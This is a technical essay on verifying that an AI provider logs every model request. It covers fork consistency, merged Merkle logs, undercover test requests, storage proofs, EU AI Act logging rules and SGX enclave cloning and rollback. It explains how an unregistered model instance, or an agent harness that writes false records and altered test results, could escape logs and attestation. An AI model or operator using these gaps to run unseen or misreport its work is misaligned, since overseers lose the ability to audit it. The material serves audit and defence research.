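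Cachin and Ohrimenko (2013), in *Verifying the Consistency of Remote Untrusted Services with Conflict-Free Operations*, give an exact test for whether one operation affects another. They describe a service as a function F that takes a state s and an operation o, and returns a new state and a response. Now compare two cases:

- o₂ alone: F(s, o₂) = (t, q)
- o₁ and then o₂: F(s, o₁) = (s′, r₁) and F(s′, o₂) = (s″, r₂)

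If r₂ = q, then o₁ doesn't conflict with o₂ in state s. If the two responses differ, it does.

Ana's change to the shared file f2 conflicts with Ben's later fetch, because the contents he gets depend on whether she made the change. His fetch doesn't conflict with her change, because she gets the same acknowledgement whether or not he fetches the file.

For a hosted model, the state is the weights w, and every request leaves them as they were:

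F(w, o) = (w, r).

Ben therefore gets the same response whether or not Ana's request came first, and no request conflicts with any other. The definition assumes that F is deterministic, whereas models often pick their words partly at random, but the random numbers can count as part of the request. (Small numerical differences between machines are a separate complication.)

If the provider secretly copies the weights and serves Ana from one instance and Ben from the other, every response is still correct for any ordering of their requests that respects real time. The combined history therefore meets the standard of linearizability, which a forked file server violates. Cachin and colleagues allow for this case, because their argument that a faulty server can always violate linearizability applies only to services where "some operations do not commute", meaning that their order affects the result.

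An inference log adds a dependence that the model lacks, because later receipts depend on earlier entries and change if one is hidden. But an instance that never writes to the log doesn't change any receipts.

In Cachin and Ohrimenko's own protocol, the server only puts operations in order. The clients store the state and compute the results themselves, so they don't rely on the server's answers. Ana doesn't have the model's weights, so she can't recompute a response and has to accept the one the server sends.

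Some hosted services do keep a little state. Anthropic is testing message threads, which store a conversation so the client doesn't have to resend it. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. Two copies of a thread could diverge, but the evidence would soon be gone unless a client had kept it.

### Agents with a memory can leave a trace

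The notes an AI agent stores between tasks are more like a shared file. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store in which every change creates a permanent new version. According to Anthropic's reference pages, software can also update a memory's current contents only if those contents match a given hash.

Suppose Ana's agent has noted that she has spent €300 of her travel budget, and someone starts a second copy of the agent. Both copies read the note, which has hash h. One books a flight for €500 and changes the note to €800, on condition that the hash is still h. The other books a hotel for €400 and tries to change the note to €700 on the same condition. The store rejects this update because the hash is no longer h. Without the condition, the second update would have replaced the first and the recorded total would have been €500 too low, though the old versions would still show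 both changes.

The rejected update shows that something else changed the note, possibly Ana herself. This check works only if both copies use the same store. If someone copies the store along with the agent, each copy updates its own notes without conflict. The two sets of notes then form a fork, which can be detected only by comparing them. A duplicate that reads the memory but never changes it leaves no new version. SUNDR closed a similar gap by recording fetches as well as changes.

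Agents can also diverge by accident. In an example from *When Child Inherits* (2026), a main agent acts on a saved view of a shared resource that doesn't include a helper agent's later change. The proposed remedy is a shared append-only log of revisions, which lets the surrounding software detect an outdated view and warn the agent before it acts. The remedy isn't certain to work, because the agent's response to the warning may still depend on the model.

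A fork in an agent's history can also be deliberate. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, lets a user start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, with permissions no wider than the original's. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) uses forks to test what would have happened if a run had gone differently. The new run copies the original's events up to a chosen point and then keeps its own log. Anyone with both logs can confirm that they share a beginning, but an auditor first has to know that the second log exists. A signed entry in the original log, naming the new agent, would let the auditor tell a declared branch from a hidden one.

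### Many logs under one head

Instances at different sites would have to agree on each new log entry to put every request to a model in one order, and requests would queue as they do in a lock-step protocol. If the connection between two sites fails, at least one of them must stop serving customers, or their orders will differ. Cachin and Ohrimenko relate this trade-off to the CAP theorem, which says that a service can't stay both consistent and available while its network is split.

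Because most inference requests don't conflict, the provider can do without a single order. Each instance can keep its own log, and a central service can merge the logs. A hypothetical version would work like this:

1. Before an instance starts work, the provider enters it in a public register, with its signing key, its site and a hash of its weights.
2. The instance puts its requests in its own Merkle tree and sends a signed head to the central service every second, even when it has been idle.
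3. The central service builds another Merkle tree from the latest heads of all the registered instances. It signs the root of this tree, and witnesses co-sign it.
4. A user's receipt contains one proof that the entry is in the instance's log and another that the instance's log is under the shared head.

With three instances, X, Y and Z, whose latest heads have the hashes x, y and z, the shared root is

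R = H(H(x, y), H(z, –)).

If X answers Ana, her receipt includes the hashes that lead from her entry to the root of X's log, and y and H(z, –), which lead from X's head to R. With 8,000 entries in each log and 10,000 instances, the two paths have 13 and 14 steps, for a total of 27, the same as for a single log of 80 million entries. If Y answers Ana's next request, her client can send the last shared head it accepted, so the provider is still tied to a history that contains her entry on X.

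Checking that nothing has disappeared takes more data for a fleet than for a single log. The shared tree changes every second as new heads replace old ones, so somebody has to check that each instance's log extends its previous version. That takes up to 14 hashes per instance, or about 4.5 MB for the whole fleet each time. The provider could reduce the witnesses' work by adding every instance head to one append-only log. Witnesses would then check only that log, and auditors would check the instances' logs.

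Merging also loses the exact order of requests that reach different instances within the same second. That order doesn't matter for independent requests, but it does for changes to an agent's memory, so those should all go in one log.

The weak point is registration. Suppose the provider starts a fourth instance, W, and never registers it. R depends only on x, y and z, so it is the same whether or not W exists. Ana's client would notice if W answered her, because W couldn't give her a valid receipt, but nobody expects a receipt if W works only for the provider.

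In Kubernetes, a model server can easily end up outside a pool. A server belongs to a pool if its labels match the ones the pool specifies. If an operator leaves the label off, the server still runs and other software can contact it directly, but the pool's endpoint picker never sends it a request. Pools exist to direct traffic, so a list of a pool's members isn't an inventory of every instance.

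Instances that leave the register cause a similar problem. When instance X stops sending heads, it may have shut down or may still be running without logging. The provider can publish a final signed head for X, but this is only the provider's claim that X has stopped.

Even when a provider logs honestly, the record of a request may be stored in a different region from the machine that processed it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several companies through Bedrock, which can automatically send a request to another region for processing. Customers who let it choose any supported region worldwide save about 10%. AWS logs the request in the region it came from and notes which region processed it. To account for the machines in Stockholm, an auditor therefore has to search the logs of every region that might have sent work there.

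### Different companies keep different logs

The company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for customers (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Claude is available through several routes. The table draws on Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* and *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the second of which describes two options on Microsoft's platform.

| Route to Claude | Who operates the service | Where the model runs |
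|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages, outside the AWS boundary |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Inside the AWS boundary |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft's Azure infrastructure |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure |

The two AWS routes have similar names but differ in an important way. On Bedrock, AWS runs the models in special accounts that their makers can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic would therefore have to rely on AWS for a count of the Claude instances there and for any log of their work.

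On Microsoft Foundry, one request can leave records with both Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic asks customers who report a problem for two request numbers, so that staff can trace the request through both companies' systems. An auditor who merged the records without matching these numbers could count the same request twice.

Some records contain no text to check. AWS's *Data retention* describes a Bedrock setting under which the service keeps none of a customer's prompts or responses. In another mode, AWS staff may review the prompts and responses but don't share them with the model's maker. A log of salted hashes could still cover these requests, but only if AWS created the entries itself.

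Customers may also reach a model through a gateway, a service that gives them access to several companies' models through one account. Langdock's *Anthropic Messages*, for example, explains that Langdock sends requests for Claude to Bedrock, Google's Vertex platform or Anthropic's own deployments, depending on the chosen model. If a gateway uses its own account with the provider, the provider's log will record the gateway as the customer, and Ana's signature won't appear unless the gateway passes it on.

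A gateway may also use a different model from the one the customer requested. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They collected answers to 55 questions from 24 models through the makers' own services, and trained software to recognise each model from features such as its accuracy and the length of its reasoning steps. They then asked each gateway the same questions five times.

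The software recognised 97% of responses from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%. Low figures suggest that a gateway substituted another model, though the tests can't show what happened inside it. Billing records weren't always reliable either. One gateway charged 62.8% more for GPT-4o than the amount calculated from its own prices and reported usage.

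Unofficial resellers are even harder to trace. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The operators of 15 were individuals who gave no clear information about who they were. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether the responses came from the advertised model.

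These tests are meant to detect a different model sold under a familiar name. An unlogged instance would pass because it has the right weights. A reseller running a stolen copy of GPT-5 could score as well as OpenAI or a reseller that forwards every request to OpenAI, but OpenAI's logs would be missing the requests sent to the stolen copy.

A provider could ask every company that runs its model to register its instances and submit their log heads for merging. The provider's claim about the model would then depend on the honesty of those companies. Limiting the claim to instances the provider runs itself would require less cooperation, but for Claude that would leave out Bedrock.

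| Assumption behind fork consistency | File server | Hosted model | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clients are honest | Plausible for a team of colleagues | No, users are strangers and the provider can open accounts | Plausible if one owner controls every copy |
| One logical server keeps one history | Yes | No, there are many instances, sites and companies | Yes, if all copies use one memory store |
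| A second active copy is a fault | Yes, if it accepts separate changes | No, providers run many instances by design | Only if nobody declared the branch |
| Hiding one operation can make another's result wrong | Yes, a reader gets old contents | Rarely, because requests are independent | Yes, if the hidden operation changed the memory |
| All operations can go in one order | Yes, with some waiting | Not practical across sites, but rarely necessary | Yes, within one agent's memory |

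## Can a log prove that nothing ran outside it?

In the fleet design, the shared log head is the same whether or not the provider also runs an unregistered instance. W. Zhao proves more generally that if an omitted action leaves every record the auditor reads unchanged, no sound way of reading those records can confirm that the log contains every action. The proof doesn't depend on how the log works, so it still applies with stronger signatures or more witnesses.

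### Two worlds with the same records

Zhao considers claims that every action of some kind meets a stated policy. An auditor applies a fixed rule to the records and reaches one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never gives "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its own records but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't change what they write. A "world" is a possible history of the period, including all its records, that fits these assumptions.

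For an AI provider, the policy could be that every request to the model has an entry in the log. Two worlds then fit the same evidence:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances running | The 425 that the provider declared | The same 425, plus W |
| Customers' requests | All in the log | All in the log |
| W's work | None | Tasks for insiders, with no log entries |
| Log heads and witness signatures | Valid | Identical to World 1 |
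| Ana's and Ben's receipts | Valid | Identical to World 1 |
| "Every request has an entry" | True | False |

The argument takes three steps:

1. The auditor reads the same records in both worlds, so the rule gives the same verdict in both.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1.
3. A sound rule must therefore give "undecidable" in both, including the world where the provider is telling the truth.

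An honest provider can't prove that nothing ran outside the log by keeping better records of the same kind. As long as someone could add an unlogged request to any history without changing the independent records, a sound rule can never return "supported". Zhao derives a separate corollary for hash chains, signatures and independent checkpoints. These methods protect the entries that the provider submits, but W's work changes neither the entries nor the checkpoints.

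An auditor who accepts some risk of error does no better. By Bayes' rule,

odds of W after reading = odds of W before × P(records | W) / P(records | no W).

If W doesn't affect how the provider logs its other work, the records are equally likely with or without W, so the fraction is 1. An auditor who thought there was a 5% chance of an unlogged instance should still think so after reading a million valid entries.

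Fork consistency has the same limit because it protects only the histories of honest clients, and W's only users are insiders who cooperate with the provider. W is in effect a permanent fork, and no honest client has a receipt from it, so clients have no conflicting views to compare. An employee could still report W, but would need evidence other than a receipt, such as internal messages or a list of running programs.

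### A hash chain that verified every false record

A log has integrity if its entries haven't changed since they were written, and completeness if every event has an entry. The two are easy to confuse because some, but not all, deletions break a hash chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents' genome-writing work for biosecurity risks, points out that a chain with its last entries cut off is still valid, so a verifier needs to get the latest head and the number of entries from elsewhere. Neither helps the verifier detect an event that was never logged.

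*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on AI agents. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record of the run. The paper examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

In their simplest test, they added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified all 28 records because it protects whatever the harness writes, true or false.

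The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, while a separate monitor recorded the programs the agent started and the files it changed. They then compared this ledger with the harness's own record. Anything in the ledger but missing from the record was an omission, and anything only in the record was a fabrication or a changed entry. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

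This was also the easiest test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In harder tests, they changed one item in each copy of a finished record, then checked the copy without looking at the original. The comparison excluded some text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as error messages it sends back to the model.

| Test | Falsehoods found | True records wrongly flagged |
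|---|---|---|
| Harness writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | Not counted |
| Altered records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 after the researchers added more |
| Altered records from another company's model, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is the strongest evidence because the researchers couldn't adjust the rules to suit the records. But all the tasks were short, with a limit of seven minutes each.

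Reading the records closely did not make up for the lack of a second account. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether aider's records were faithful. Of the 14 records with a missing reply, one model called seven unfaithful and the other called eight unfaithful. But the models also rejected honest records, five of 13 for one model and 11 of 14 for the other, so neither could tell when a reply was missing.

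Omissions also happened without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Everything in those records was accurate and in the right order, and only the outside ledger revealed the gaps.

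The ledger must cover every route by which the harness could mislead someone. In another 14 runs, the researchers changed any failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the record, so the proxy's log contained the same false result. The monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs in which a test failed.

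The ledger was trustworthy if the harness could reach the model only through the proxy and whoever ran the experiment was honest. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, the researchers enforced the first condition by cutting off every other network connection, but they assumed the second. To test the ledger without that assumption, they obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from those runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

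Neither condition carries over to an inference log. An agent's harness has to call a model that another company runs, so that company can act as a witness. But a provider suspected of running an unlogged instance would have to be its own witness. The provider also controls its own network, so nobody else can force W's traffic through a proxy.

### When someone records all the traffic

An auditor who has a trusted record of everything that enters and leaves a server can check the server's work in full. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Dana, whose company runs a web application, such as a wiki, on Amazon's cloud. Dana can't see what happens on Amazon's machines and wants to know whether they run the application as written.

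A device called a collector, at the edge of the company's network, records every request employees send and every response they receive. The server separately reports how it handled the requests. Tan and colleagues assume that the collector's record is accurate but that the server's reports may be false. An auditor, which they call the verifier, reruns the application on the recorded requests and accepts only if it gets the recorded responses.

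Rerunning everything would take as much computing as the original work, so their system, Orochi, groups requests that follow the same path through the program. It runs each group together and does any shared calculation once. In the paper's example, a program adds x and y, takes the larger of that sum and z, and reports whether the result is odd.

| Step | Request 1: x = 1, y = 3, z = 10 | Request 2: x = 2, y = 4, z = 10 | Calculations |
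|---|---|---|---|
| Add x and y | 4 | 6 | Two |
| Take the larger of the sum and z | 10 | 10 | Two, with one shared result |
| Check whether it is odd | No | No | One |

The grouping comes from the server's untrusted reports, but a false grouping doesn't help the server. If two requests in a group follow different paths, the verifier rejects. If the reports leave out a request, the verifier produces no response to match the one in the collector's record, so it also rejects. The server can't reduce the number of requests it must account for, because the collector keeps the record of them.

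For stored data, Orochi takes the value of each read from the most recent write in the server's log, and checks that the program would have made the logged writes. It also checks that all the operations fit into an order consistent with when requests and responses passed the collector. If the verifier instead trusted the server's report of what each request had read from the database, the server could invent both the data and a matching response.

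In tests with three web applications, Orochi's audits were 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than rerunning each request separately. Recording the reports added roughly 10% to the server's work. The speedup would probably be much smaller for a language model. Different prompts produce different numbers from the first layer onwards, so requests would share few calculations. The auditor would also need the model's weights.

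The guarantee depends on what the collector records, and Dana's device records only the traffic between Dana's company and the server. If Amazon started a second copy of the wiki and used it internally, none of that traffic would pass through the device, and every recorded response would still be correct. Tan and colleagues guarantee only that if a server passes, it either ran the program on the requests it received or did something "externally indistinguishable from that", which includes running the program a few more times in private.

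The collector also can't tell who is behind a request. Tan and colleagues assume that the server can't make clients send false requests, because it could use them to add legitimate-looking events to the history. They consider this assumption plausible for Dana's colleagues but less so for a public website. An AI provider could easily send false requests from sham accounts.

To rule out W, a collector would have to record the traffic of every machine that could run the model, including machines the provider hasn't declared. Network taps could do this at a known site, but someone would still have to establish that there are no other sites.

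### What users and undercover testers can catch

Despite the two-worlds proof, there are still many chances to catch a provider that hides work it does for customers, because every honest user who keeps a receipt is an independent source of evidence. A single receipt with no matching log entry disproves the claim that the log contains every customer request.

Zhao proves the same asymmetry for agents. One authenticated action contradicts the claim that every action had permission, if a complete record of permissions has none for that action. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every action.

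An auditor needn't wait for users to come forward. It can open ordinary accounts, send requests of its own and look for them in the log. If the provider omits a share p of requests at random and can't recognise the tests, the probability that n tests include at least one omitted request is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the omission rate p is 1%, an auditor who runs 100 tests has a 63% chance of catching the provider. The auditor needs 299 tests for a 95% chance and 459 for a 99% chance, or about 15 a day for a month. The tests cost very little, and the number needed depends on the omission rate rather than the size of the service.

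A clean result sets a limit on the omission rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If all 1,000 test requests appear in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the provider omits less than about 0.3% of requests. On a service with ten million requests a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 omissions a day.

The number of accounts used for the tests also matters. Suppose the provider omits every request from one account in a hundred and logs all the others. An auditor who sends 300 tests from a single account has only a 1% chance of catching the provider, because either all 300 are missing from the log or none are. Sending one test from each of 300 accounts brings the chance back to 95%. If the provider hides only the requests of a few large corporate customers, an auditor with personal accounts won't detect the omissions.

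A provider might also sell access to an unlogged instance through a reseller. An undercover auditor could buy from the reseller, get responses that seem to come from the provider's model, and find none of them in the provider's log. This would be suspicious but not conclusive, since a thief with stolen weights could supply the same responses. In a similar example from Zhao, a firm's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, or a person may have used the account, so the verdict on that email remains undecidable.

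Tests can't detect W if it takes requests only from insiders. No outside request reaches it, so the share of tests it handles without logging is zero, and the formula gives a zero probability of detection for any n.

### Proving at least n copies, but not at most n

A provider might instead offer to prove how many copies of the weights it holds. Storage proofs address a related problem, in which a customer pays a company to keep several copies of a file and wants to know that it isn't keeping just one. The customer makes each copy different, because if they were identical, the company could answer every question about them from a single copy.

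In a typical scheme, a slow but reversible calculation turns the file into n encoded versions, E₁ to Eₙ, each with its own key. The customer keeps the root of a Merkle tree for each version. Occasionally, the customer asks for randomly chosen blocks and allows, say, one second for the reply. The company sends each block with the hashes that connect it to the root. If the company has deleted E₃ and recreating a block takes an hour, it will miss the deadline. If it has deleted only 1% of E₃, 459 random requests have a 99% chance of including a missing block, just as with the undercover tests.

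When the company passes for all n versions, the customer has good evidence that it stores at least n. But a company with n + 1 copies can set one aside and respond exactly as it would with n. Any test in which people demonstrate what they have has this limit, because they can always keep quiet about the rest. A provider that wants to prove it has no secret copy needs evidence of a maximum number of copies, which such a test can't provide.

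To get an upper limit, an auditor has to know the total capacity. Suppose a machine has 1,000 GB of storage, and the auditor requires the provider to fill 900 GB of it with random data and return that data on request. A 500 GB model can't fit in the remaining 100 GB. But the auditor still needs to know that the machine has no other storage and that the provider has no other machines. Even an exact count of stored copies wouldn't show how many were running, because a copy can sit on a disk unused.

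### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs that the AI Act requires must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor systems once they are on the market and in use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the log must also include the time of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require anyone other than the system's provider to keep a record.

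Because the article covers only high-risk systems, an instance that a company uses solely for internal research may fall outside it altogether.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirement to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems already on the market by those dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

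Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

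The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which combines two properties that auditors of a log have to test separately. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was working from logs that the system itself generates. That definition doesn't require an independent record. If the final standard requires one, the clause on log protection would be a natural place for it.

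*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists the international standard's requirements clause by clause. They cover what triggers logging, which errors to record, how long to keep logs and who may read or delete them. The summary doesn't mention a second writer. Zhao finds a similar emphasis in an internet standards draft on the identity of AI agents, which requires tamper-evident audit records but has no field that could reveal an unrecorded event.

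Zhao recommends that standards require each deployment to name a second writer for every important type of action and regularly compare the two records. To protect privacy, the second record should contain only what is needed for the comparison. A mail gateway can keep the second record for an agent's emails, but W's work for insiders may never pass through a system that an outsider controls.

The 2026 regulation also gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers over the companies it supervises directly. It can inspect premises, order access to AI systems, require companies to preserve data and appoint independent auditors. Companies that answer its requests with incomplete or misleading information face fines. An inspection could find an unlogged instance, but the inspectors would first have to know which buildings to visit.

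## Can secure hardware limit the number of copies?

Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can report which code it is running. This report would give an auditor evidence that doesn't come from the provider's own records. The machine's owner can start and stop a program in the TEE but, if the hardware works as designed, can't read the program's memory or change its code. Intel's version for servers is SGX, where each protected program is called an enclave.

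An AI provider could run its model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) together with software that logs every request. Users could then check remotely that the logging software is in place. But to rule out an unlogged copy, the hardware would also have to limit how many copies of the model can run.

### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation is a signed report from the hardware about the software it loaded. Suppose Ana's client wants to check a machine before sending it her contract. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the exchange:

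1. The client sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The processor has already hashed the program's code and settings when it loaded them. It signs this hash, called the measurement, together with the nonce.
3. The client verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, compares the measurement with that of software it trusts, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.

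If all three checks pass, Ana has good evidence that a genuine TEE started with the approved software. The nonce stops the machine from replaying an old report. But these checks usually happen only once. NVIDIA, whose recent GPUs can take part in attestation, describes attestation as typically "a one-time startup event".

An enclave's attestation report doesn't show how many other copies are running. Two enclaves with the same code have the same measurement. Their reports contain details that tell different machines apart, but *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) explains that SGX gives outsiders no way to distinguish two such enclaves on the same machine. Perfect reports from 425 machines therefore show only that at least 425 copies are running, and a test of stored copies has the same limit.

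An attestation also doesn't show whether a program's saved data is current. An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it has to save anything it will need later to an ordinary disk. It seals the data before saving it, which means encrypting it with a key that depends on the processor and the enclave's code. The machine's owner can't read or alter the sealed data, but can keep old versions and supply one when the enclave restarts. The enclave has no way to distinguish an old version from the latest one.

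### Rollback and cloning

Wilde and colleagues define the two resulting attacks with a small example. An enclave E has a state s and a function f, which takes the current state and an input and returns the next state. E seals each new state to disk. Suppose that E keeps an inference log, so that its state is the log head. It starts from s₀, then receives Ana's request i₁ and Ben's request i₂. With an honest owner, the states are

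s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), s₂ = f(s₁, i₂).

In a rollback attack, the owner stops E after it has sealed s₁ and restarts it with s₀. When Ben's request arrives, E computes

s₂′ = f(s₀, i₂).

In a cloning attack, the owner starts a second enclave, E′, with the same code on the same machine, and gives both of them s₀. Ana's request goes to E and Ben's goes to E′:

s₁ = f(s₀, i₁), s₁′ = f(s₀, i₂).

Either way, Ben gets a log without Ana's request. An untrusted file server creates the same kind of fork when it hides an operation, but here genuine hardware runs approved code on both branches. A rollback needs an old state but only one enclave at a time, while a clone can start from the latest state but has to run alongside the original.

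SGX prevents anyone from duplicating a running enclave along with its memory, because the hardware ties each encrypted page to one enclave. Data sealed on one machine can't be decrypted on another. But the owner can start as many enclaves with the same code as the machine has room for, and they all get the same sealing key. If a user attests one enclave and gives it a secret, which it then seals, every enclave with that code on the machine can read the secret.

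### One in five applications

Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 that were vulnerable to cloning. Eleven had no protection against forks, and the other three used a hardware counter that stopped rollbacks but not clones. The findings come mainly from reading the applications' designs, though the researchers had carried out an attack on a working application in earlier research.

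Databases did worst, with nine of 14 open to cloning. An attacker can run two copies of a database and send Ana to one and Ben to the other, so neither sees the other's changes. Clones also weaken services that mix many users' traffic to hide who made a request. If the operator spreads 1,000 users over ten clones, each user hides among 100 people instead of 1,000.

None of the seven machine-learning applications was on the list of 14. Briongos and colleagues counted an application as vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit its state, and a program that just runs a model has little state to exploit. SGX still doesn't prevent clones of these applications, and an extra copy would break a provider's promise to run a fixed number of instances even if it gave every user a correct answer. The figure of one in five therefore measures how often clones harm an application's users, and is little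 evidence of how often an owner could create one.

### Counters and trusted third parties

The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. Each time E saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the state. If the counter is at 7 and the owner restarts E with a state marked 6, E stops. But a clone that starts from the state marked 7 passes the same check, and the original and the clone can then handle different requests at the same time.

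*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) also describes practical problems with counters. If a machine crashes after raising its counter but before saving its state, the enclave may report a rollback even though the owner did nothing wrong. Raising a counter can take several milliseconds, which is slow for a busy server. Each counter belongs to one machine, so a cloud company can't easily move the program to another. According to Briongos and colleagues, SGX programs in the cloud have no hardware counters.

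A trusted third party can stop both attacks if an enclave has to consult it whenever the enclave's state changes. Eleven of the 72 applications used this approach, nine of them with a shared ledger such as a blockchain. The third party also needs protection. In ROTE, a group of enclaves on several machines serves as the third party, but an attacker could clone the group during startup to create two "trusted" parties. ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to prevent this, and a later system, NARRATOR, relies on a blockchain.

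A blockchain doesn't help if an enclave can answer without consulting it. Wilde and colleagues found cloning attacks on three blockchains in use. On one of them, Phala, an operator could run two copies of the same program and choose which one answered a query, so a user might get outdated information. On another, Ten, an operator could start extra enclaves to improve its chances of proposing the next batch of transactions, because the hardware didn't enforce the limit on copies that the system assumed.

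One remedy is to give each enclave a new identity every time it starts. Clones then have different identities, and a register can admit one and refuse the rest. Wilde and colleagues find that this can protect enclaves that keep no changing state, which fairly describes most inference. The remedy also makes it harder to add and remove machines, which large providers do all the time.

### A memory that users share

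Lightweight Collective Memory, a protocol by Brandenburger and colleagues, gives users fork-linearizability without counters. Each user's client stores the sequence number of its last operation and a hash of the history up to that point. The enclave stores the same two values for every user.

The client sends them with its request for each new operation. The enclave compares them with its own record and stops if they differ. Otherwise it carries out the operation, gives it the next number and adds it to the hash chain.

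Suppose Ana performed operations 1 and 3 and Ben performed operation 2. The server now clones the enclave, so that T and T′ both have the same record:

- Ana's last operation: 3, with hash h₃
- Ben's last operation: 2, with hash h₂

Ana's next request o goes to T, and Ben's next request p goes to T′. Both pass the check, and both become operation 4:

h₄ = H(h₃, o, 4, Ana)

h₄′ = H(h₃, p, 4, Ben)

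If the server later sends Ana to T′, her client presents 4 and h₄. T′ still has 3 and h₃ for her, so T′ halts. The same happens if the server sends Ben to T. As in SUNDR, the server must keep Ana and Ben apart forever.

The clients do much less work than in earlier protocols because the enclave checks the operations for them. As in FAUST, clients also learn which operations are stable, here meaning that a majority of clients are known to have seen them. In tests with a simple database, the protocol reached 72% to 98% of the speed of the same database in SGX alone. The database in SGX alone ran at 42% to 78% of the speed of the unprotected version.

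Brandenburger and colleagues assume that all users trust one another and share a single key for messages to the enclave. A provider that opened one sham account would get that key and could forge the enclave's replies. The protocol also detects a clone only when an honest user moves from one copy to the other, so it misses an instance that serves only insiders.

### Enclaves that look for their own clones

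*No Forking Way* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2023) presents CloneBuster, which lets an enclave look for clones of itself without help from users or a third party. CloneBuster uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the machine share.

Enclaves with the same code choose the same part of the cache and keep filling it with their own data. Each one measures how long it takes to read that data back. If the reads are fast, the data is still in the cache, so the enclave is probably alone. If they are slow in a regular pattern, another copy is pushing the data out.

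Other programs use the cache too, so the signal is noisy. Even with a demanding program in the background, CloneBuster achieved an F1 score of up to 0.99 out of 1. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of clones detected. CloneBuster slowed applications by at most 4%. It can also be adapted to allow a set number of copies and raise an alarm only when there are more, which is close to what a provider with a declared number of instances would need.

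CloneBuster works only among enclaves on one machine, because different machines don't share a cache. It also doesn't detect rollbacks, so the CloneBuster paper recommends using it with counters. And it depends on each copy running the CloneBuster code, so it can't detect a copy that the provider runs in an ordinary program outside any enclave.

### Apple logs software, not requests

SGX was not built to run large models; in 2017, an enclave had at most 128 MB of protected memory. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early TEEs also needed specially written software, while newer confidential virtual machines can run ordinary programs. Wilde and colleagues studied blockchains built on SGX but expect other TEEs to have similar limitations.

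The best-documented AI service of this kind is Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, before a device sends a request, it gets a list of available servers, called nodes, and checks each node's certificate and attestation. It encrypts the request only for nodes whose software matches a release in a public, append-only log. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update comes out, so that researchers can inspect it.

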